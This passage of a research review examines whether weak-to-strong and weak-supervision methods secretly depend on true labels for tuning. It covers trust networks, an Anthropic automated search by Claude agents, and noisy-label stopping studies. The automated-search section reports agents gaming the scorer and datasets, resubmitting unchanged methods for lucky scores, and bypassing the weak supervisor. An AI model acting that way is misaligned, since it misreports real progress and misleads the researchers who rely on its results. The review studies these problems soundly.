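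How well the classifier transfers is also uncertain. After training on ARC, it separated SciQ questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, its AUC was 0.48. The labels were therefore useless on the task that differed most from ARC, and a threshold of 0.8 would have no reliable meaning there.

### How much weak data to keep

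In *Trust Functions*, a small network estimates from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is correct. It learns this from a related task with true labels. The student then trains only on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct, and the number of labels to keep is a hyperparameter.

For question answering, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many weak labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. Counting the correct ones requires true labels for the target training set, but the cap makes those true labels irrelevant on datasets where the supervisor gets more than 2,000 right. The team used the count only to set the amount of data, not to pick individual examples. The amount of data also affected training length, because students trained for three epochs on fewer than 2,000 examples and for one epoch otherwise. For mathematics, the team counted correct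 answers similarly, then reduced the number to allow for the network's mistakes.

Every method kept the same number of examples, so the comparison between filters is fair. But the ceiling was also trained on only that many true labels. A ceiling trained on all the available labels might have been higher, which would make the students' results look further from it.

For chess, the team fixed the number of trusted puzzles at 50,000. Their trials suggest this was a sensible compromise but not the best choice for every student. Qwen3-1.7B solved 27.4% of the test puzzles with 25,000 trusted puzzles and 25.4% with 50,000. Qwen3-4B did better with 50,000, solving 35.4% rather than 33.5%. An experimenter with true labels could have chosen the number separately for each student and gained up to 2 points, though some of that might be luck.

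Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested choosing the cutoff with a small labelled sample from the target task. They used 3,000 labelled chess puzzles to look for a cutoff that would keep the error rate among trusted labels below 10%. The chosen cutoff kept 16.1% of the puzzles, and the error rate on new puzzles stayed below the limit. However, their safety margin is valid only for a cutoff fixed in advance, and they had tried 3,000 cutoffs. With a standard correction for that many attempts, no cutoff would have qualified. They acknowledge this and suggest either testing fewer cutoffs or using separate data to check the chosen one.

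A similar problem affects their claim that students often match training on true labels. They call a result "near-lossless" when a statistical test can't distinguish the two students. The team chose the direction of this one-sided test after seeing which student scored higher, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. When the p-values are doubled to correct for this, five of the 21 results no longer show a clear difference. Two of those had favoured the trust network and three had favoured true labels. A test can also find no clear difference because it was too small to detect one.

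The team's measure of success starts from the untrained student's accuracy instead of the supervisor's, so it is stricter than PGR when the untrained student is already better than its supervisor. This was true by a wide margin when Qwen3-0.6B supervised Qwen3-14B on question answering. Unfiltered weak labels recovered 87% of the gain from training on true labels, while PGR would be 0.97. The trust network raised accuracy from 86.0% to 87.1%, slightly above the 87.0% that the student reached with true labels. That closes the remaining 13% gap on the team's measure but adds only 0.03 to PGR.

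### Which methods have the most to choose

Methods that learn which weak labels to trust have the most settings. The team tuned six for the trust network alone, including its depth, width and learning rate. The experimenter must also choose which activations to feed it and how many labels to keep. Methods that combine several supervisors have the next most, including the number of supervisors and how quickly their weights change. The confidence loss has a maximum weight, a warm-up and a threshold rule. Mixed losses have one or two weights, and the reverse losses that Yao and colleagues proposed add none.

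Some of these choices greatly affect how well the filter works. On chess, a trust network that read the supervisor's last output token had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.74 when it read the last token of the question. But a developer could make this choice on a related task with true labels, which is how Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network itself. Their networks transferred well from one set of multiple-choice questions to others, with an average AUC of 0.92. A network trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions scored only 0.56, so settings chosen on a very different task may not transfer either.

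A large hyperparameter search space is a reason to suspect that a method depends on true labels. With more settings to try, researchers are more likely to find one that scores well by chance or suits only one dataset. They also need some way to choose among the settings, and comparing scores on true labels is usually the easiest.

The number of settings tried matters less than which labels were used to rank them and how much the results varied between them. A large grid doesn't prove that a gain depends on true labels, because many settings may make little difference, or researchers may have chosen them on other tasks. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the confidence loss had the largest grid and still often lost to plain training. A method whose best setting was chosen from six by test score can depend more on true labels than one whose setting was chosen from 192 using held-out weak labels.

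## Methods found by automated search against true-label scores

An Anthropic study published in April 2026 probably relied more heavily on true-label scores than any other weak-to-strong study. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents searched for better training methods with unlimited access to true-label PGR scores. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the authors had tuned by hand. A developer without true labels couldn't give the same agents these scores.

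### The search and its baselines

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student, partly because a training run takes less than two hours. They built three yes-or-no tasks. Each has separate training data for the supervisor and the student, plus two test sets, one similar to the training data and one from a different or harder source.

| Task | Training data and similar test set | Different or harder test set |
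|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two replies is better | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Math: is a solution correct | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Coding: is a program correct | TACO, easy to medium problems | TACO, medium-hard to very hard problems |

The agents searched only on the chat task. The team kept math and coding for transfer tests because agents had found ways to solve those tasks without using the weak supervisor or the student's own knowledge.

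The four earlier methods were training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, an unsupervised method based on the student's answers before training, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The two authors spent seven days tuning these methods. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

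True-label scores don't account for all of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97. Each agent also started from its own loosely worded research direction, such as reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents had the same unlimited scores but no assigned directions, and Anthropic reports that it reached almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. Variety of ideas therefore seems to have added nearly 0.3, though this rests on one team of each kind. Some tuning also needs no true labels. Wen and colleagues point out that an agent can see from the training logs that a run has become unstable, change the hyperparameters and try again.

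### How the test set became a validation set

Each score influenced what the agents tried next, so the 0.97 is the best result on the same data that guided the search. Wen and colleagues therefore regard their test set as effectively a validation set. The second test set did not avoid this problem, because the agents received scores on it too.

The clearest case is the agent that repeatedly trained new models from the one with the best-scoring seed. Each new model can keep any real advantage that model had, but not the part of its score that came from luck on those particular test examples. Developers can avoid choosing a seed by combining the predictions from many. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, does this without true labels by training with 16 seeds, discarding the extreme predictions and averaging the rest.

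Agents also exploited the scorer and the datasets in other ways, and Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. It doesn't say whether it also disqualified results from selected seeds. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Suppose the agents requested 1,000 scores for equally good students, with 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling. By a rough calculation, luck would make the best PGR about 0.20 too high on average if the students' errors were independent, and about 0.10 too high if they had a correlation of 0.75. Both are far less than the rise of 0.74. But the calculation assumes that agents don't use earlier scores to plan later submissions, and agents that do can overfit faster.

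Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied this kind of overfitting with Claude research agents on eight datasets. After an ordinary search, they gave a fresh agent the training data and a 32-token summary of the winning strategy, but no validation data. The fresh agent largely matched the original result, so the gains can't have depended much on quirks of the validation set. They then gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Anthropic's agents were between the ordinary search and this one, since they saw scores but no labels and had one number to maximize.

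Bertran and colleagues also tried telling agents only whether each submission beat the best so far. The agents did at least as well as with full scores. Anthropic could use the same restriction to limit overfitting, but its agents would still depend on true labels, because each "yes" or "no" would be computed from those labels.

Agents in other automated research have also resubmitted methods in the hope of a lucky score. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a 2026 account of experiments at Arcadia Impact, one agent called the score "noise-dominated" and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten other problems, such as making a model less deceptive. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 submitted methods for cheating, and 26 of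 those were re-runs of an unchanged method. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked.

That team still regards its best result, picked from about 150 scored methods, as biased upwards. It also set aside a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model there on all ten problems. The weak-to-strong experiment apparently had no chat data set aside in this way, so it is unknown how far the 0.97 would fall on new examples of the same task.

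### Two of the methods and their settings

Wen and colleagues give pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, whose PGRs range from 0.62 to 0.93, but not for the one that reached 0.97. Two of the five show how much the number of settings can vary.

The simpler one, a two-phase curriculum, scored 0.68. The student first trains for two epochs on the half of the weak labels about which the supervisor is most confident, then for three epochs on all the weak labels at half the learning rate. The idea is that confident labels are more often correct, so the student should learn the task mainly from good examples, and the smaller steps should keep it from forgetting the task when it trains on the noisier labels.

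The other method scored 0.78. It corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them, in four steps:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, with several prompt wordings and with the replies in both orders. Its answers give a prior probability for each reply.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how stable that preference is across prompts, and whether the two models agree. It is fitted to the weak labels, so it needs no true ones.
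3. Combine the prior and the error rates by Bayes' rule into a corrected probability, and soften it where it is uncertain.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, then repeat the correction with the student's predictions in place of the untrained model's. Do this twice.

For example, suppose the untrained model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. Suppose also that the supervisor picks B in 40% of the cases where A is better and in 70% of the cases where B is better. The corrected probability of A is

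$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.40}{0.70 \times 0.40 + 0.30 \times 0.70} = 0.57$$

so the label switches to A. If the untrained model had given A only a 55% chance, the result would be 0.41 and the label would stay at B. The method therefore needs a strong model with fairly clear preferences before training.

| Method | Settings shared with plain training | Settings the method adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
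| Two-phase curriculum | learning rate, epochs in the first phase | share of labels in the first phase, epochs in the second phase, reduction in learning rate | 5 |
| Posterior labels | learning rate, epochs | prompt wordings, conversion of preferences to a prior, softening of confident labels, softening of uncertain labels, number of correction rounds | 7 |

These counts leave out routine choices such as batch size. The count of seven for the posterior-label method is a minimum, since an experimenter could also change what goes into the estimate of the supervisor's errors.

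Tuning several of these settings on held-out weak labels would work poorly. The posterior-label method helps by changing some of the supervisor's labels, so an experimenter who tuned for agreement with those labels would tend to choose settings that change few of them. The curriculum is easier to run at fixed defaults. Its published values are round numbers, which suggests the agents didn't tune them finely, though they may have discarded other schedules.

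The pattern of improvement during the search is another hint that settings mattered. At first, the methods became more complex as PGR rose, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed. Better settings or luckier seeds would produce this pattern, but so would replacing one idea with a better one of similar complexity.

### Transfer to math and coding

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' chat methods to the other tasks. They later tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic reports the exact scores for math and coding.

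| Method | PGR on chat | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | math | PGR 0.94 |
| Best method | 0.97 | coding | PGR 0.47 |
| Second method | not stated | math | PGR 0.75 |
| Second method | not stated | coding | worse than the supervisor |
| Posterior labels | 0.78 | Claude Sonnet 4, chat helpfulness data | gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

On math and coding, the team retuned the hyperparameters but did not add or remove any part of a method. The team doesn't say which labels it used to retune them. Each dataset had only training and test splits, and the only evaluation the team describes is the PGR scorer, so it probably used true-label scores from the test data. It could instead have set aside some weak labels. If it did use the scorer, 0.94 and 0.47 both come from oracle tuning, so they show that the method can work on a new task, but not that a developer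 could find the right settings for that task without true labels.

Luck on the chat test set explains little of the drop on coding. It would have inflated the chat score equally for any comparison, but the best method scored only 0.03 lower on math than on chat, and 0.50 lower on coding. Selecting with true labels can also favour methods that work on chat but depend on something that coding lacks. Anthropic acknowledges that its agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, and suggests having them search on several tasks at once.

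A more specific explanation for the second method's drop is that it relies heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which are much less accurate on coding than on math. When those predictions are poor, the method gives weight to the wrong source, and better hyperparameters may not fix that. The best method may have a similar weakness, but Wen and colleagues don't report one. Model size is unlikely to have caused either drop, because the math and coding tests apparently used the same two small models.

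### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The production trial changed the student, the data and the training system together, so the causes of its result are harder to separate. According to Wen and colleagues, it also used the posterior-label method, whose PGR on chat was 0.78, rather than the best method, which scored 0.97. Anthropic's shorter summary says instead that the trial used the agents' most effective method. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method does on a large model.

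Wen's team blames the student model's preferences between the two replies, which were too weak before training to correct the labels much. In the example above, a prior of 50% gives reply A a corrected probability of only 36%, so the supervisor's choice stands. The team had asked the model for a single-token answer, A or B, and suspects that this format failed to elicit the model's knowledge. Letting the model reason before it answered might have produced clearer preferences.

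Too little tuning is a less likely cause, since the 0.5 points came from the best configuration the team tried. Scale may still have contributed. The team warns that ideas found on small models might not carry over to large ones, and this trial combined a weak signal with a larger model. Running the method on Sonnet 4 with the original chat data, and on the small models with the production data, would help separate the two effects.

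### Why these scores give no tuning gap

The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 compares different methods, the lower-scoring of which two people had already tuned, and the fall from 0.97 to 0.47 compares different tasks, so neither is a tuning gap. The experiment includes no search without true-label scores and no method tuned on weak labels for comparison.

The math result comes closest to limiting how large the tuning gap could be. The team retuned the best method before it scored 0.94 on math, and doesn't report its score with the chat settings. That score could have been anywhere from close to zero to almost 0.94, so the tuning gap could be negligible or nearly the whole gain. If the method had scored 0.94 with its chat settings unchanged, and if no student could beat the ceiling, retuning on true labels could have added at most 0.06.

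Wen and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone with modest computing resources could narrow this down. The two-phase curriculum would be a good place to start because its published values can serve as fixed defaults on math. An experimenter could try two other values for each of its five settings, changing one at a time. Including the default, that makes 11 runs and takes about a day of training per seed. They could then pick one student by its score on held-out weak labels and another by its score on half of the test set, and compare both with the default on the other half.

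## The same test in research on weak and noisy labels

Researchers were training models on cheap, error-prone labels from keyword rules, crowd workers or web searches long before the first weak-to-strong experiments. Many in this field, known as weakly supervised learning, also tuned their methods on true labels that the methods were supposed to do without. Several teams have since tuned without those labels, and they covered more methods and settings than the weak-to-strong studies have.

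### Five methods without true validation labels

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five methods on eight English language tasks, such as sorting news by topic, judging film reviews and finding names in text. Most of the weak labels came from simple rules, such as marking a film review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented". The student was always RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model from 2019.

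| Method | How it uses the weak labels | Combinations of settings in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | learns from them directly | 9 |
| L2R | weights each one to improve results on the validation set | 9 |
| MLC | has a second model correct them, guided by the validation set | 18 |
| BOND | learns from them, then from the student's own confident predictions | 72 |
| COSINE | as BOND, with an extra loss term against overfitting | 216 |

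The team chose hyperparameters and stopping points on a validation set with true labels, then on the same examples with labels from the rules. In a third version they used no validation data and drew five sets of hyperparameters at random. They measured each method's gain relative to the performance of the weak labels themselves:

$$G = \frac{\text{method} - \text{weak labels}}{\text{weak labels}}$$

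All five methods beat the weak labels when validated on true labels, and COSINE and L2R did especially well. With weak validation labels, they did about as well as the weak labels or worse. Settings chosen on weak labels were no better than random ones. L2R and MLC use the validation set during training, so they can't run without one.

G and PGR have the same numerator, so when one is zero the other is too. The tuning gap was therefore nearly the whole gain for every method, and the most successful methods lost the most. Luck on the test set can't explain this, because the team chose settings on separate validation data. Having too few validation examples can't be the whole explanation either, since the news task had 12,000 of them.

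The search ranges may partly explain why weak labels did no better than random choice. All the learning rates were between 0.00002 and 0.00005, so there was probably no disastrous value to rule out using weak labels.

### Tuning on true labels or training on them

The methods needed only a few true labels to become useful again. With five per class, they often beat the weak labels, and the benefit of adding more usually levelled off at around 30 per class. But true labels can also be used for training, and Zhu and colleagues trained directly on them with one fixed set of hyperparameters and no early stopping. COSINE, which used the true labels only for tuning, did better than direct training when there were fewer than five per class. On most of the classification tasks, direct training did better once there were more than about 10 per class. For finding names, direct training needed more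 labels to outperform COSINE, up to 400 labelled sentences on one dataset, though that was only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences COSINE trained on.

Plain training on the weak labels, followed by training on the true ones, also worked well. It matched or beat COSINE and L2R when they got the same extra training. But with 50 true labels per class, starting from weak labels added less than a point on six of the eight tasks.

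Zhang, Cai and colleagues (*Stronger Than You Think*, 2025) objected that these tasks were too easy. They assembled tasks with more classes, classes of very uneven size or specialist content, and wrote some of the rules more carefully. They then tested how many true labels it took for training on true labels alone to match training on both true and weak labels.

- On Banking77, which sorts customer questions into 77 types, it had not caught up with 1,000 true labels. Accuracy was 84.9% with true labels alone and 86.5% with both kinds.
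- On Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories, the catch-up point was also above 1,000. The advantage was small by then, at 0.7 points with about 1,450 true labels.
- On Claude9, which looks for unfair clauses in terms of service, 200 true labels gave an F1 score (a measure that here counts rare classes equally) of 0.35 alone and 0.58 with weak labels.
- On ChemProt, a task about chemicals and proteins, better rules doubled the catch-up point from about 800 to 1,600 when the team measured F1.

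The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels on Banking77 is only 13 per class, close to the threshold of about 10 that Zhu and colleagues found. The comparison also changed, because the weakly supervised methods could now train on the true labels as well as tune on them.

The newer study provides no counter-evidence on tuning without true labels. Zhang and colleagues picked hyperparameters at random from the earlier search ranges, but they still used true labels to decide when to stop training and did not try stopping on weak labels. They also looked at some labelled examples when writing rules, so true labels could also have influenced the result that way.

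Their replication of the earlier results gives some evidence of which choices matter. The table shows accuracy with 50 true labels per class on five of the original tasks. The two middle columns are for plain training on weak labels.

| Task | Weak labels (%) | True labels choose all settings, Zhu and colleagues (%) | True labels choose only the stopping point, Zhang and colleagues (%) | Trained on the true labels, Zhu and colleagues (%) |
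|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 81.2 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 88.0 |
| Yelp | 73.3 | 82.0 | 86.8 | 95.0 |
| IMDb | 73.9 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| TREC | 62.6 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 93.0 |
| ChemProt | 55.1 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 72.0 |

Training with random hyperparameters and using true labels only to decide when to stop did better than full tuning on three tasks and at most 1.3 points worse on the other two. For plain training, most of the benefit of true labels therefore seems to come from choosing when to stop. The evidence is rough because the two teams used different code and the replication's results on TREC varied by almost 10 points between runs. It also covers only learning rate and warm-up. COSINE's confidence threshold, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, could matter much more.

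In the Yelp row, tuning on true labels gives a PGR of about 0.40 if 95.0% is taken as the strong ceiling. Tuning on weak labels would bring that close to zero if Yelp is typical of the eight tasks.

### No stopping, noisy stopping and clean stopping

*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to end training on mislabelled images. The paper mainly studied privileged information, which means facts about the labelling process that are available only during training, such as which annotator gave a label and how long it took. A model can use these facts to account for a wrong label without learning a false link between the image and the label.

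They tested plain training and four other methods. TRAM has two outputs, one that receives the privileged information and one that doesn't, and uses only the second after training. Approximate full marginalization (AFM) trains with the information, then averages its predictions over many possible values of it. The other two methods are distillation with and without privileged information, which trains a teacher model and then a student that imitates it.

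In CIFAR-10H, people labelled small photographs, and the team deliberately kept a wrong label wherever an annotator had given one, so 35.4% of the labels were correct. In ImageNet-PI, 16 neural networks supplied the labels, and 16.2% of them were correct. The table gives accuracy on true test labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10H: no early stopping | Noisy labels | True labels | ImageNet-PI: no early stopping | Noisy labels | True labels |
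|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 42.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| Distillation, no privileged information | 45.2 | 47.9 | 53.4 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Distillation, privileged information | 45.2 | 45.4 | 53.9 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 51.0 |
| TRAM | 59.2 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| AFM | 61.2 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

On CIFAR-10H, the ranking of methods depended on whether hyperparameters were tuned on noisy or true labels. With noisy labels, TRAM was slightly ahead of AFM, and distillation with privileged information came last, almost 10 points behind plain training. With true labels, AFM led TRAM by 3 points, and distillation was level with plain training. A researcher who tuned only on true labels would therefore miss how far distillation falls behind plain training when only noisy labels are available.

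The "true labels" columns reflect more than the choice of when to stop training, because the team also used those labels to choose hyperparameters. Distillation has an extra hyperparameter, a temperature that controls how soft the teacher's predictions are, which may explain part of its 8.5-point improvement. Chance in the selection probably affected the results too, since the validation set had only 400 images and plain training got slightly worse when the team tuned it on true labels.

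ImageNet-PI looks more like a weak-to-strong experiment, since its labels come from models. Tuning with true labels added at most 0.6 points there and left the ranking unchanged. But this isn't good evidence that weak-label tuning is safe, because early stopping made almost no difference on this dataset and the team searched over very few settings, so the choice of tuning labels could have little effect. They also made a network's predicted probabilities more even and then drew each label at random from them, so many of the mistakes were random, unlike those of a weak supervisor.

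### When noisy labels are good enough

The strongest evidence for tuning on noisy labels comes from studies that use artificial label errors. Toner and Storkey compared early stopping on noisy validation labels with early stopping on true ones, in 60 combinations of dataset and loss function. Stopping on noisy labels did as well in 93% of them, but by a lenient criterion that counts two results as a match if their ranges over three runs overlap. On one dataset, stopping on noisy labels averaged 53.9% and stopping on true labels averaged 75.1%, which counted as a match because the noisy-label results varied by 28 points.

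The two rules also diverged as soon as the most common label for a class was no longer the correct one. And noisy labels did not work as well for every hyperparameter as they did for stopping. On a dataset where 42% of labels were systematically wrong, using the noisy labels to decide when to stop training a neural network gave nearly the best stopping point. When Toner and Storkey used them to choose the depth of a decision tree on the same data, accuracy was 18 points below the best available.

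Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, found that labeling mistakes made by rules are harder for the language model BERT to handle than random ones. They compared random mistakes in English news with mistakes from keyword rules applied to Yorùbá and Hausa headlines.

| Labels | Share wrong | No early stopping (%) | Stopping on noisy labels (%) | Further gain from true labels (points) |
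|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, random mistakes | 40% | 84.5 | 92.4 | 0.1 |
| English, random mistakes | 70% | 43.8 | 85.5 | 2.0 |
| Yorùbá, rules | 33% | 63.9 | 64.7 | 1.9 |
| Hausa, rules | 50% | 47.0 | 47.0 | 1.1 |

Using noisy labels to decide when to stop training captured nearly all the benefit of early stopping when the labels had random mistakes, but when rules produced the labels, it captured only about 30% in Yorùbá and none in Hausa. The Yorùbá figure is close to the one-third captured by stopping on weak labels in OpenAI's experiments. The test sets are small, though, and a difference of 1.9 points in Yorùbá is only about seven headlines.

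*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the widest range of methods. In partial-label learning, annotators who are unsure can give an image several candidate labels. The team tuned 26 methods twice, once using true labels and once using how often a model's prediction was among the candidates. Each time, they chose both the hyperparameters and the stopping point this way, then measured accuracy on separate test data.

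Tuning without true labels lowered scores by an average of 0.9 points when the candidate sets combined the answers of ten annotators. The average loss was 1.6 points when each set came from one annotator and more often left out the correct label. In the one-annotator case, three methods designed for sets that may omit the correct label lost 3.5 points on average, and the other 23 lost 1.3. ALIM lost the most, at 5.1 points. With a different neural network, both groups lost about 1.8 points, so these results don't show that methods for correcting bad labels depend more on true labels than other methods do.

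### What carries over to a strong pretrained student

In the test by Zhu, Shen and colleagues, tuning on weak labels removed the whole gain. That result does not fully carry over to the OpenAI and EleutherAI experiments, where students still generally beat their supervisors when weak labels determined when to stop training. Something about the rules or the student must have made Zhu and Shen's test harsher.

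The rules are the more likely cause. A keyword rule makes simple mistakes that a student can learn quickly. One of the original ChemProt rules looked for "not" and could match "notable". In the OpenAI experiments, students also got worse much sooner when the mistakes followed an easy pattern. A small language model's mistakes are systematic too, but they probably follow subtler patterns. If so, studies of rules overstate the loss for weak-to-strong training, and studies of random mistakes understate it. The loss from crowd workers' labels should fall in between, because some of their mistakes are slips and others are common confusions.

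A result measured with one kind of label may not hold for another, even if the two have the same error rate. Li and Cai give an example with two sets of supervisors whose average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest mistakes.

The students also differ. RoBERTa-base is pretrained but far smaller than GPT-4, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks from scratch. Zhu, Shen and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by comparing RoBERTa-base with versions pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words. With little pretraining, the student learned the weak labels faster than the true answers and struggled to beat them at any point. The full version did better on true labels than on weak ones early in training, then drifted towards the weak labels. More prior knowledge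 therefore creates a gain that can be lost if training stops at the wrong time, which fits the early peaks in OpenAI's large-gap pairs. This doesn't imply that weak labels become less useful for locating the peak.

The change in ranking on CIFAR-10H is a more general warning, because it requires only that methods differ in how much they benefit from true labels, as they did in OpenAI's stopping comparison. The value of a few true labels may also carry over, but only to tasks that experts can check. If experts can check ten examples per class, training on those examples is at least worth trying.

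Converting these losses to PGR can change which ones are largest. On CIFAR-10H, the labels were 35.4% accurate and a network trained on true labels reached 88.4%, a gap of 53 points, so AFM's loss of 6.6 points is about 0.12 in PGR. The average loss of 1.6 points in the harder partial-label test would be 0.32 in PGR if the supervisor and ceiling were 5 points apart.
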